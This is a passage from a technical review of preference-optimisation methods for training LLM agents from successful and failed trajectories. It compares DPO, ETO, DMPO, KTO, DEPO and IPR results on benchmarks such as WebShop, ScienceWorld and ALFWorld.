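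Jung, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving Agents*, attribute more of the problem to the losing attempts. An agent that knows little about a task fails badly, so its attempts are easy to tell from an expert's. DPO then mostly raises the probability of the expert trajectories, and the model drifts towards a small set of examples without learning what separates a good attempt from a nearly good one.

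Their remedy is to train a second agent to produce failures that come close to success. Both agents start from the same fine-tuned model. The failure agent trains with DPO on pairs of failed attempts, with the higher-scoring attempt as the winner, so its attempts move closer to success. The main agent then trains on three kinds of pair: expert trajectories against its own failures, expert trajectories against the failure agent's failures, and one agent's failures against the other's. The two agents alternate training for three rounds on WebShop and ScienceWorld.

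Jung and colleagues report consistent improvements over ETO and other baselines on those two benchmarks and on a database-query task. However, they set a modest threshold for near misses, a reward of 0.6, because failures scoring 0.7 or 0.8 made up less than 1 per cent of attempts. Using near misses may also conflict with the finding by Razin and colleagues that training on pairs with similar outputs can lower the winner's probability, since a near miss is likely to resemble the winner. Jung and colleagues add the fine-tuning loss on the winner with a weight of 0.1, which should offer some protection against this.

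### Starting without an expert

ETO relies on expert trajectories for its initial fine-tuning as well as for its winning examples. Song and colleagues tested this on WebShop by letting Llama-2-7B-Chat explore without the initial fine-tuning. They sampled varied attempts at each task and paired attempts that earned different rewards. ETO alone lowered the mean reward from 17.9 to 12.5, while rejection sampling raised it to 48.4. Rejection sampling followed by ETO reached 51.2, well below the 63.1 from fine-tuning on expert trajectories.

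Song and colleagues conclude that an agent with no expert demonstrations to learn from should learn from its successes first and its failures afterwards. They don't explain why ETO alone made the agent worse, but the DPO loss suggests two possible reasons. The untrained model made a fully correct purchase on only 7.5 per cent of test tasks, so many winning attempts must have been poor ones that beat worse ones. DPO can also widen the margin between two attempts while making both less probable, and an untrained agent has no reliable behaviour to fall back on. Rejection sampling avoids both problems because it only raises the probability of attempts that scored well.

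### Whether failures add anything to successes

Results with a newer model cast doubt on ETO's advantage over rejection sampling. Zhou, Li and Zeng (2026), in *Token-level Advantage Policy Optimization from Negative Feedback in Multi-Turn Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B on the same three environments. Across the five test sets, fine-tuning averaged 74.2, DPO on pairs 80.2 and rejection sampling 84.4. Rejection sampling beat DPO on all five. Zhou and colleagues describe the DPO baseline only briefly, so it may differ from ETO in the number of rounds or the choice of pairs. The newer model's attempts may also vary more than Llama-2's did, which would help rejection sampling.

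Sarangi and Sinha (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, examine the question mathematically. They consider training on successes alone, with unlimited data, and compare it with a loss that also contrasts successes with failures. Suppose a starting policy $\pi_0$ chooses action $a$ in state $s$, and the attempt then succeeds with probability $Q(s,a)$. If $V(s)$ is the policy's overall chance of success from that state, training on successes alone produces the policy

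$$\pi_0^+(a\mid s)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

Suppose a task has a single decision between two equally probable actions, which succeed 80 and 40 per cent of the time. The overall success rate is 60 per cent. The better action accounts for two-thirds of the successes, so a policy trained to imitate them chooses it two-thirds of the time and succeeds in 67 per cent of attempts. The better action accounts for only a quarter of the failures, and a contrastive loss can use that difference to push the policy further towards it.

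For tasks with a single decision, Sarangi and Sinha prove that adding the contrast never hurts if the weight on the successes and the margin by which the winner must outscore the loser are both large enough. The contrast strictly helps if some of the actions that can succeed are better than others. With a small margin, training on the combined loss can do worse than training on successes alone.

The guarantee doesn't extend to tasks with several decisions. Sarangi and Sinha construct such a task in which training on successes alone works better than including failures, for every choice of margin and weight. If the loss measures probabilities relative to a reference policy, as DPO's does, the trained policy is still guaranteed to be no worse than the one that collected the data. Their loss uses a hinge, which has no effect once the margin is reached, instead of DPO's smooth curve, and it compares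 single actions rather than whole trajectories. The theorems therefore can't be used to predict ETO's scores, but they do show that including failures doesn't always help.

### Recovering the useful parts of failures

Rejection sampling throws away every failed attempt, and for hard tasks that can be most of the data. It also skews the training set towards easy tasks, since those produce the successes. In *NAT*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-3.5 solved 41 per cent of their HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several sources, on the first try. A second try added only 8 points and a third only 4. Nearly half the questions therefore had no successful attempt to imitate or to use as the winner in a preference pair.

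ETO keeps failed attempts, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes the agent goes wrong from its first action, when the first bad action may come much later. They tried to locate the error by comparing single actions, but this gave worse results than comparing whole trajectories.

JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) filters individual steps in a strong teacher model's failed attempts, rather than whole attempts. The researchers read 20 failed software repair attempts and judged that at most 24 per cent of the steps went in the wrong direction, while the rest were useful or harmless, such as finding and reading the relevant files. The project that produced the attempts had discarded about 61 per cent of its runs because they failed.

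In this method, a second language model, the critic, reads a failed attempt in one pass and labels each action as good, unnecessary, a mistake or a recovery. The researchers then exclude the mistakes from the fine-tuning loss but leave them in the text. Finally, they train the student on both the successful attempts and the failed attempts processed this way. Because the mistakes remain in the text, the student can learn how the teacher recovered from them without learning to make them.

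JetBrains Research tested this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on SWE-bench Verified, averaging seven runs for each result. Each pool of successful or failed attempts held 5,000.

| Training data | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 |
| Failures | 27.7 |
| Successes and failures | 28.5 |
| Failures with mistakes masked | 29.7 |
| Successes | 30.9 |
| Successes and failures with mistakes masked | 32.2 |

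Most of the improvement comes from simply copying a stronger model, even when that model fails. Adding unfiltered failures to the successes lowered the score by 2.4 points, while adding masked failures raised it by 1.3. The combined set has twice as many attempts as the successes alone, so that comparison isn't quite even. But the unfiltered mixture is just as large and did worse, so the masking matters. The result also depends on the critic, which can leave mistakes in the data if it is too lenient or remove useful steps if it is too strict.

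Wang and colleagues use a simpler approach that needs no critic. They fine-tune on both successful and failed attempts, adding a sentence to each prompt that asks for a correct solution if the attempt succeeded or an incorrect one if it failed. At test time they always ask for a correct solution. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, this method averaged 55.9 per cent accuracy on four mathematics tests, compared with 51.0 per cent when training on successes alone.

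The labels account for only part of the gain. Training on unlabelled failures had already raised accuracy to 54.9 per cent, whereas unfiltered failures did harm in software repair. Wang and colleagues say that the effect depends on the quantity and quality of the failures. Their DPO baseline scored 49.6 per cent, but it learned from the small model's own exploration, not from GPT-3.5's attempts, so the comparison is weak evidence about DPO itself.

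### Training on unpaired attempts

Pairing also reduces the amount of usable data. A task with six failures and no success yields no success–failure pair, and ETO uses at most one attempt per task in each round. KTO avoids this problem because it doesn't need pairs. *STEVE* (2025) trains an agent to operate a Windows computer, and it uses KTO because the agent performed poorly at first and produced a large imbalance between good and bad samples. It also collects attempts over several rounds, since the failures of a single fixed agent tend to be alike.

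*Bathys* (2026) reports a more direct comparison for a search agent. Using the same pool of attempts, KTO produced a better and more stable model than DPO, and the developers started online reinforcement learning from the KTO model. They caution that the two methods received the data in different forms, so the difference may not be due to the loss function alone. DPO did slightly better overall in the mathematics experiments by Xiong and colleagues, where the many attempts per problem made good pairs easy to find.

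Zhou and colleagues take the comparison from groups instead of pairs, as GRPO does. They call their method token-level advantage policy optimisation (TAPO). The fine-tuned agent attempts a task several times, and each attempt gets a reward $R_i$ of 1 for full success or 0 otherwise. The method then measures each attempt against its group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage $A_i$ of about +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If only one succeeds, it gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so a success gets more weight when it is rarer. All eight attempts contribute to training, whereas a single pair would use only two.

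TAPO assigns each attempt's advantage to every token the agent wrote in it, but ignores tokens the model was almost certain about. This filter removes roughly half of the tokens, on the theory that real decisions happen where the model is unsure. Training raises the probability of the remaining tokens in successful attempts and lowers it in failed ones, but limits how far each probability can move. A smaller term in the training objective continues ordinary fine-tuning on the successful attempts.

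With Qwen3-4B, TAPO averaged 89.4 over the five test sets, 5 points above rejection sampling and 9 above DPO. On WebShop, rejection sampling did about as well as TAPO, scoring 82.1 to TAPO's 81.9.

The filter contributes more to TAPO's lead over rejection sampling than the failed trajectories do. On WebShop and the two unseen test sets, rejection sampling averaged 81.7, TAPO without the filter 83.6, and the full method 87.0. Raising the filter's threshold from 0.01 to 0.04 lowered the average on the two unseen sets from 89.6 to 84.0, which is worse than using no filter. The 87.0 average combines results from the third pass through the data on WebShop and ScienceWorld with results from the fifth on ALFWorld. With the same stopping point for all three, the best average was 86.0.

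A method that doesn't need pairs may still need successful attempts. Zhou and colleagues discard any group in which every attempt fails, so the agent learns nothing from the hardest tasks, even when an attempt began well. For these groups, *Learning from Viable Failure Prefixes* (2026) estimates how promising the early steps of a failed attempt were and credits them accordingly. When attempts at the same task differ in outcome, the method compares them in the usual way.

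## Trajectory length and the weight of each turn

Two attempts at the same task rarely take the same number of turns. An expert may finish in five, while an agent that keeps repeating itself continues to the turn limit. DPO on whole trajectories adds up one log-ratio per turn, so the longer attempt contributes more terms to the comparison.

### How extra turns distort the comparison

Suppose training has made every action in both attempts slightly less probable, with a log-ratio of −0.2 per turn. The log-ratios then sum to −0.8 for a 4-turn winner and −2.4 for a 12-turn loser. The winner appears to be ahead by 1.6, but only because it has fewer turns. *Limite 1B* (2026), a language model's technical report, describes this bias for single answers, where part of the gap between two summed log-ratios reflects length rather than quality.

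Extra turns also change what the model learns from a pair. DPO pushes down the probability of every action in the losing attempt, so eight useless repetitions get eight pushes, while the wrong purchase at the end gets one. *SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case with conversational agents in SOTOPIA. Models trained on three turns from a losing conversation against one from a winning conversation, or five against three, could no longer interact normally. A model trained on one losing turn against three winning turns still could, though it was hardly better than before preference training. The paper attributes the failure to the partition function, which cancels in its derivation only when both sides have the same number of turns. But the mismatch is equally large in both directions, and only a surplus of losing turns broke the model, so the extra downward pushes seem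 a likelier cause.

The telescoping argument still holds, because the optimal policy's sums are correct for trajectories of any length. The problem arises during training, while the model is still far from optimal and has only a few thousand pairs to learn from.

### Constraining visits instead of actions

Shi and colleagues deal with length as part of a new derivation, which leads to direct multi-turn preference optimisation (DMPO). DPO's penalty compares the probabilities that two policies give to the actions in a state. DMPO's penalty compares how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action. The technical name for this frequency is the discounted state-action occupancy measure. With turns counted from 0, it is

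$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=\frac{1}{G_T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{k}\,P_{\pi}(s_k=s,\,a_k=a),\qquad G_T=1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}$$

where $T$ is the number of turns. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later visits count for less, and dividing by $G_T$ makes the frequencies sum to one.

The idea comes from research on imitation. A penalty on actions gives little guidance in states that the expert never reached, whereas a penalty on visits favours actions that lead back to familiar states. The new objective is

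$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\big[r(s,a)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(d^{\pi}\,\|\,d^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

and the same algebra as in DPO gives

$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{d^{*}(s,a)}{d^{\text{ref}}(s,a)}+\beta\log Z$$

Here $Z$ is a single constant because it normalises over all state-action pairs instead of over the actions in one state.

A trajectory's discounted reward contains the constant $\beta\log Z$ once per turn, with weights $1,\gamma,\gamma^2$ and so on, which add up to $G_T=(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$. This total is larger for longer trajectories, so the constant doesn't cancel when the winner and loser differ in length. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each trajectory's reward by its $G_T$. Both rewards then contain exactly $\beta\log Z$, and subtracting one from the other removes it.

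The last step turns visit frequencies back into action probabilities. A state includes the whole history, so the agent can reach it by only one route. Its frequency is a product of the probabilities of all the actions and replies along that route, and the replies cancel between the two policies. If $\rho_k$ is the log-ratio of the action in turn $k$, this leaves

$$\log\frac{d^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)}{d^{\text{ref}}(s_t,a_t)}=\sum_{k=0}^{t}\rho_k$$

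The first action's log-ratio appears in the expression for every turn, and the last action's only in its own. Collecting everything that multiplies $\rho_t$ gives its weight:

$$\phi(t,T)=\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^{T}}\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\gamma^{k}=\frac{\gamma^{t}\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^{T}}$$

The DMPO loss is the trajectory-level DPO loss with these weights added:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1}\phi(t,T_w)\,\rho_t^{w}-\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1}\phi(t,T_l)\,\rho_t^{l}\right)\right]$$

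Ma and colleagues object to two steps. They argue that multiplying the rewards by $\gamma^t$ counts the discount twice, because the visit frequencies already include it. They also find no justification for dividing by length, except that it makes $Z$ disappear. The second objection matters because the division changes the assumption about preferences, so that the chance of one attempt beating another depends on their average rewards per turn instead of their totals.

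Shi and colleagues concede that there may be no policy that produces the visit frequencies in their solution. Suppose an agent chooses between A and B on the first turn of a two-turn task and has only one possible action on the second. If the reference policy chooses between A and B at random and there is almost no discounting, each of the four combinations of state and action has a frequency of 0.25. If only the action after A earns a reward of 1, and $\beta$ is 1, the formula raises the frequency of that action to 0.48 and lowers the other three frequencies to 0.17. No policy can produce these frequencies, because the agent can't reach the state after A more often than it chooses A. Shi and colleagues conclude that, in general, no loss function can rigorously optimise the objective in multi-turn environments, and they call DMPO a good approximation. They add that it is exact in many cases,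 but don't list them.

DMPO learns from the same kind of pairs as DPO, so any protection the new penalty offers in unfamiliar states must come from the weights on each turn.

### What the weights normalise

With $\gamma=0.5$, the weights in a 3-turn attempt are 1, 0.43 and 0.14. In a 5-turn attempt they are 1, 0.48, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03. The first turn always has a weight of 1, so the total grows with length, from 1.57 for three turns to 1.84 for five. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the weights approach $(T-t)/T$ and their total approaches $(T+1)/2$. The table gives the total weight of an attempt.

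| Turns | Plain DPO | DMPO, γ = 0.5 | DMPO, γ = 0.9 | DMPO, γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.57 | 1.93 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.84 | 2.79 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.99 | 4.65 | 5.5 |

"Length normalisation" is therefore a misleading name, because the division produces an average of running sums, in which early actions are counted repeatedly. In a true mean, the weights would sum to 1 at any length. *Limite 1B* uses a true mean, dividing the summed log-ratio by the number of tokens, with $\beta$ set to 5.

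With a small $\gamma$, extra turns add almost nothing to DMPO's total weight, but a plain discounted sum would also level off, without any division. With $\gamma$ near 1, a 10-turn attempt has 1.8 times the total weight of a 5-turn attempt, not much less than the factor of 2 under plain DPO.

The weights also shrink the signal from late mistakes. In the hair-treatment pair from WebShop, the two attempts had summed log-ratios of +2 and −3, and the losing attempt's premature "buy now" accounted for −3.5. With $\gamma=0.5$, that action has a weight of 0.14. The sums become +0.67 and −0.06, and the gap falls from 5 to 0.72. The first two turns are the same in both attempts and almost cancel, so the weights affect this pair much as a smaller $\beta$ would. Pairs that differ from the first turn keep more of their signal.

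This makes it harder to compare the two losses fairly. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that length normalisation effectively lowers $\beta$, and that adding it to a token-weighted loss hurt performance on two chat benchmarks. Shi and colleagues searched nine values of $\beta$ and ten of $\gamma$ for DMPO, but do not describe a similar search for plain DPO.

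In *DiaTool-DPO*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried dividing DMPO's weights by their total so that they sum to 1. They were training assistants to ask for missing details before using a tool, and to decline requests that no tool could serve. In their training pairs, the preferred trajectories were longer than the rejected ones when the assistant should ask (an average of 4.1 turns, against 2.8) and shorter when it should decline (one turn, against an average of 2.3).

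With Llama-3-8B, plain summed DPO scored 80.6 per cent on asking for details. Adding position weights lowered the score to 77.8 per cent, and then dividing by the total raised it to 83.3 per cent. These percentages are consistent with a test of 36 cases, in which the drop would be one case and the rise two. Each result comes from a single run. Adding a fixed margin by which the winner must lead raised the score to 91.7 per cent, but only when combined with the division.

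Jung, Lee and colleagues suggest that early turns mattered less in their test because they supplied the correct history before each turn, so mistakes couldn't compound. Their formula for the weights also lacks the factor $\gamma^t$. If they used it as printed, the 3-turn weights at $\gamma=0.5$ were 1, 0.86 and 0.57, much flatter than DMPO's.

### Noisy losing trajectories

Shi and colleagues built their pairs as in ETO, but always with the expert trajectory as the winner. Some of the agent's losing attempts contained repeated actions or meaningless words. They used these attempts as the losers in the "noisy" setting, but removed them in the "clean" setting and used the remaining attempts instead.

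The table gives mean rewards out of 100 in the noisy setting, with the spread over three random seeds. Both models have 7 billion parameters and are now old.

| Test set | Llama-2, DPO | Llama-2, DMPO | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 64.1 ± 0.2 | 66.6 ± 0.7 | 63.7 ± 0.7 | 64.3 ± 0.8 |
| ScienceWorld seen | 60.1 ± 0.4 | 61.9 ± 0.3 | 70.0 ± 0.3 | 70.8 ± 1.5 |
| ScienceWorld unseen | 57.6 ± 0.1 | 58.4 ± 0.5 | 62.9 ± 0.8 | 65.1 ± 0.4 |
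| ALFWorld seen | 47.4 ± 0.4 | 43.3 ± 0.4 | 74.5 ± 0.4 | 74.2 ± 1.2 |
| ALFWorld unseen | 54.0 ± 0.5 | 55.0 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 0.4 | 88.8 ± 0.0 |

DMPO has the higher mean in eight of the ten comparisons, but only three of those leads are clearly larger than the spread: with Llama-2 on WebShop and on seen ScienceWorld tasks, and with Mistral on unseen ScienceWorld tasks. The largest gap in the table is on seen ALFWorld tasks, where Llama-2 scored 4.1 points lower with DMPO, about ten times the spread. With Mistral, DMPO's lead on unseen ALFWorld tasks is less than one task out of 134. The spread understates the uncertainty because it covers differences between training runs but not the choice of test tasks.

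Noisy losing trajectories seem to have hurt performance substantially in ALFWorld. Both losses left Llama-2 far below the 60.0 and 67.2 that Song and colleagues obtained from fine-tuning alone. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists DMPO's ALFWorld scores from training on these noisy trajectories beside ETO's scores from Song and colleagues' own experiments. This hides the effect of the noise and makes DMPO look much worse than a like-for-like test would justify.

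To test the effect of length, Shi and colleagues split the noisy ScienceWorld pairs into three equal groups by the length of the losing trajectory and trained Mistral on each group. DPO's score fell rapidly as the losing trajectories got longer, while DMPO's held up. They attribute this to length normalisation, but the discount could explain the result equally well. With $\gamma=0.5$, the turns after the tenth have a combined weight of about 0.002, however many there are.

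Their experiments with different values of $\gamma$ on WebShop are consistent with this. Both models did best with a smaller $\gamma$ when the losing attempts were noisy and a larger one when they were clean. A small $\gamma$ gives little weight to the end of a losing attempt, where an agent stuck in a loop produces most of its noise. It also gives little weight to the end of the expert's attempt, which wastes useful information if the losing attempts are clean.

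### Clean losing trajectories

In the clean setting, Shi and colleagues compared DMPO with their own run of ETO. They used Llama-2 and left out ALFWorld.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld seen | ScienceWorld unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 63.1 | 56.8 | 56.0 |
| ETO | 69.8 ± 0.3 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 61.1 ± 0.3 |
| DMPO | 70.1 ± 0.3 | 72.4 ± 0.5 | 61.7 ± 0.2 |

DMPO and ETO are level on WebShop, where the gap of 0.3 points is no larger than either method's spread. On unseen ScienceWorld tasks, DMPO leads by only 0.6 points. Its 3.9-point lead on the seen tasks is about eight times the spread and is the paper's best evidence for DMPO. But with the same base model, Song and colleagues had reported ETO scores of 73.8 on the seen tasks and 65.0 on the unseen ones, both higher than DMPO's. Their fine-tuned agent started from 67.4 on the seen tasks, against 56.8 here. DMPO's lead therefore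 holds within one laboratory's set-up, but the two laboratories' ETO scores differ by more than the two methods' scores do.

Using clean losing trajectories helped more than switching to the DMPO loss. Moving from the noisy setting to the clean one raised DMPO's scores by 3.5, 10.5 and 3.3 points on the three test sets, while replacing DPO or ETO with DMPO raised scores by at most 3.9 points in either setting.

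### Later tests and other ways of weighting turns

Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with the ETO and DMPO losses on the same pairs of conversations, so their comparison is cleaner than most. They averaged ratings of goal achievement and the relationship between the characters over three conversation partners. ETO scored 5.45 and DMPO 5.43, compared with 5.16 for the fine-tuned model. With Mistral, DMPO beat ETO by similarly small amounts. They too print the weights without $\gamma^t$, so they may have used the flatter version.

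*LiteCoder-Terminal* applied DMPO to command-line agents, using a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and $\gamma=0.7$. The researchers ran two attempts in each of 602 synthetic environments and formed a pair whenever one attempt passed a larger share of the automatic checks. The success rate rose from 4.8 to 6.1 per cent on Terminal Bench 2.0 and from 21.5 to 23.0 on Terminal Bench Pro, but fell from 14.7 to 14.4 on Terminal Bench 1.0. The 1.3-point gain on Terminal Bench 2.0 is smaller than the fine-tuned model's own spread of 1.8 points over four runs. Without a plain DPO run for comparison, it is hard to tell what effect the turn weights had.

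Weighting turns by position is a problem on long tasks of this kind. The expert trajectories in that project average 27 turns. At $\gamma=0.7$, the first ten turns of a 27-turn attempt carry 97 per cent of the total weight, so DMPO would hardly train the agent on the second half of the task.

Results on single answers give some support for weighting early turns more heavily. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) reports consistent improvements over DPO from giving tokens less weight the later they come in the answer. But an agent's decisive mistake can come at any point. In one failed attempt that Zhao and colleagues examined, the critical errors came in turns 10 and 11, where the fine-tuned model's uncertainty about its actions was also unusually high.

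The method weights turns by that uncertainty instead of by position. It gives a higher weight to turns where the reference policy's average log-probability per token for the action falls below a cut-off. With Qwen2.5-7B, adding these weights to DPO gave 72.3 on seen ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 69.1 for ETO, and changed the other three scores on ScienceWorld and ALFWorld by less than a point. The full method, which also replaces the DPO loss with one from imitation learning, scored highest on all four test sets. Its largest further gain was on unseen ALFWorld tasks, from 87.3 to 90.1.

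### Making brevity part of the preference

A difference in length can be meaningful. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (2026) trains phone agents to act as users with different attitudes to privacy would, and some of the differences in the steps they take reflect those attitudes. A shorter attempt may also be better because every turn takes time and costs money.

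Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DEPO*, reward brevity directly. They extend KTO, which needs no pairs, by adding a bonus to the log-ratio of each attempt marked good:

$$b(\tau)=\frac{\alpha_1}{\text{average tokens per turn}}+\frac{\alpha_2}{\text{number of turns}}$$

With both constants set to 3, a good attempt gets a bonus of 0.66 if it has 5 turns of 50 tokens and 0.53 if it has 6 turns of 100 tokens, while bad attempts get no bonus.

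The training data are skewed towards short attempts even before the bonus is applied. Chen and colleagues generated attempts by tree search with a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, and sorted them by reward, then kept attempts of fewer than 7 turns as good examples and attempts of more than 7 as bad ones. They had another model shorten the reasoning in the good examples. They tested the method on WebShop and on BabyAI, a grid world with commands such as "go to the red ball". The table gives tokens and turns averaged over all attempts.

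| Environment and model | Method | Success (%) | Mean reward | Tokens | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning | 47 | 79 | 840 | 6.4 |
| | KTO | 48 | 67 | 776 | 9.0 |
| | DEPO | 50 | 72 | 633 | 7.8 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 44 | 75 | 1,014 | 6.3 |
| | KTO | 54 | 76 | 886 | 8.2 |
| | DEPO | 56 | 80 | 726 | 7.7 |
| BabyAI, Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning | 77 | 71 | 836 | 13.1 |
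| | KTO | 87 | 81 | 342 | 10.1 |
| | DEPO | 88 | 82 | 327 | 9.3 |
| BabyAI, Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 47 | 43 | 2,062 | 22.5 |
| | KTO | 58 | 57 | 1,199 | 22.8 |
| | DEPO | 75 | 69 | 893 | 16.7 |

DEPO beats KTO on success, reward, tokens and turns in all four cases. The headline figures are harder to interpret because they use different baselines. The 60.9 per cent cut in tokens is for Llama on BabyAI, compared with fine-tuning, and KTO alone had already cut tokens by 59.1 per cent. The 26.9 per cent cut in turns and the 29.3 per cent rise in success are for Qwen on BabyAI, compared with KTO. On WebShop, both models took more turns after DEPO than after fine-tuning, and Llama's mean reward was lower.

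Qwen's average number of turns fell sharply overall, but among successful attempts it rose from 5.7 with KTO to 7.0 with DEPO. The overall average probably fell because fewer attempts failed, and failed attempts tend to be long. The average among successes may have risen because the extra successes came from harder tasks that need more turns.

It isn't clear how much of DEPO's lead comes from the bonus. The bonus is a fixed number for each attempt, so it can affect training only by changing how strongly that attempt counts. As the formula stands, with $\beta=0.2$, a bonus of 0.66 reduces an attempt's weight at the start of training by only about 0.4 per cent, and the bonus is meant to have the opposite effect. Yet when Chen and colleagues removed either half of the bonus, Llama's success rate on WebShop fell from 50 to 43 per cent. They report no spread over repeated runs, so chance may account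 for some of these differences. They also tried a matching penalty on bad attempts, which lowered performance for both models and made Llama use 46.5 per cent more tokens on BabyAI.

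## Comparing single actions in the same state

Even when DPO weights turns differently, it still compares whole attempts. Step-level methods compare two actions that the agent could take in the same state, and train it to prefer the better one. The number of turns then matters much less, but most environments score only finished attempts, so every step-level method needs a way to judge an action partway through an attempt.

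### Good actions in losing attempts

Credit assignment is the task of working out which actions caused an outcome. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the subject, reports that agents' attempts last from 10 to more than 100 turns. If the only mistake in a failed attempt is a wrong tool call in turn 3, training on the outcome penalises dozens of correct later actions just as heavily. *InT* (2026) locates the first error in failed attempts at reasoning problems and finds that many of these attempts start well and go wrong only later.

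*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a side effect in online reinforcement learning. An agent whose tool call fails tends to try again, and the retry may run without error. If the final answer is still wrong, training penalises the successful retry along with the failed call. Because retries are more common in incorrect attempts, training may discourage the agent from recovering from failed calls. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, still lists turn-level credit as an open problem and treats a single reward spread over the whole attempt as the standard approach.

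*SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong et al., 2026) gives an example from a simulated household. The agent must move a peach from the fridge to a dirty plate, and safety requires it to wipe the plate first and close the fridge. An agent trained with DPO on whole safe and unsafe attempts put the peach on the dirty plate and stopped. An agent fine-tuned on safe attempts wiped the plate but then kept placing the peach until it ran out of turns. An agent trained on pairs that differed only at the unsafe step did the whole task correctly.

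The loss for such pairs, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}$, is ordinary DPO with a state $s$ in place of the prompt and two actions in place of the answers. Under the optimal policy, an action's scaled log-ratio equals $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state. Both actions start from $s$, so the partition-function term $V(s)$ cancels, leaving only the difference in $Q$. The derivation also holds when replies are random, because $Q$ averages over them. But the judge has to estimate that average, and a single playthrough gives a poor estimate.

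### Why ETO's step-level version failed

Song and colleagues tested a step-level version of ETO on WebShop. They replayed the expert's first $t-1$ actions, let the agent choose action $t$, and then had it finish the task alone. If the agent's final reward was lower than the expert's, they labelled the expert's action $t$ as preferred over the agent's. The table gives mean rewards for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

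| Pairs | Learning rate | β | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | – | – | 63.1 |
| Whole trajectories | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 67.4 |
| Single actions | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 8.3 |
| Single actions | 10⁻⁷ | 0.5 | 62.8 |
| Both kinds | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 64.3 |

Step-level training with the settings that worked for whole trajectories made the agent worse than the original model, which scored 17.9 before any fine-tuning. A lower learning rate and a stronger penalty prevented the collapse, but the agent still did no better than the fine-tuned model it started from. Song and colleagues suggest that the final reward was too inaccurate a measure of how good a single action was.

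The measure is also biased against the agent's actions. Suppose the agent's action is as good as the expert's, but the agent spoils 40 per cent of tasks with a later mistake. In those cases, the comparison labels a good action as the loser. The opposite error is rare because the expert trajectories were selected for high rewards. Many of the mislabelled actions were probably very similar to the expert's, such as a search with slightly different wording. Training on pairs of similar outputs can make the winner less probable as well as the loser.

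### Judging actions by sampled continuations

Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, address this bias by having the same agent finish the task after either action. Their method, known as IPR, uses a frozen copy of the fine-tuned agent as the scorer. From each action, the scorer plays the task to the end five times, and the average final reward becomes the action's score:

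$$\hat r(s_t,a_t)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} r\big(e^{(i)}\big)$$

The agent's action counts as a mistake if it scores lower than the expert's action by more than a set margin and the agent's attempt ends with a lower reward than the expert's.

Scores based on five samples are still noisy. Suppose two actions are equally good and each leads to success 60 per cent of the time, with a reward of 0 or 1. By chance alone, the expert's action will score higher in about 37 per cent of comparisons, and more than 0.5 higher in about 5 per cent. The margin was 0.5 on ALFWorld but only 0.01 on WebShop, where rewards are graded. To measure the scorer's accuracy, Xiong, Song and colleagues compared its rankings on WebShop with those from a hand-built rule that scores each page by how close it is to the right product. The rankings agreed on up to 82 per cent of pairs, and stronger scorers agreed with the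 rule more often.

IPR scores single actions, but its loss compares everything from that action onwards. The winner is the rest of the expert trajectory, and the loser is the rest of the agent's attempt. IPR adds this loss to the trajectory-level DPO loss and the fine-tuning loss on the winner. The table gives mean rewards for Llama-2-7B. In the InterCodeSQL benchmark, the agent answers questions by querying a database. Step-PPO trains on the same step scores with online reinforcement learning.

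| Method | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld seen | ALFWorld unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 60.2 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 57.2 | 68.6 | 72.4 |
| Step-PPO | 64.0 | 60.2 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 74.7 |

IPR scores highest on every benchmark, but on unseen ALFWorld tasks it completes only three more of the 134 tasks than ETO. Its WebShop score also depends on when training stops. It was 63.6 after the first round, 68.2 after the third, 71.3 after the fourth and 68.1 after the fifth. The table uses the best round for each method. The results with other models are more persuasive, because IPR beat ETO by 2.3 to 5.8 points on both WebShop and InterCodeSQL with Mistral-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B.

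Removing the step-level loss lowered the WebShop score to 66.4, while removing trajectory-level DPO lowered it only to 70.2. Removing the fine-tuning loss had the largest effect, lowering the score to 61.8 on WebShop and from 61.3 to 31.7 on InterCodeSQL.

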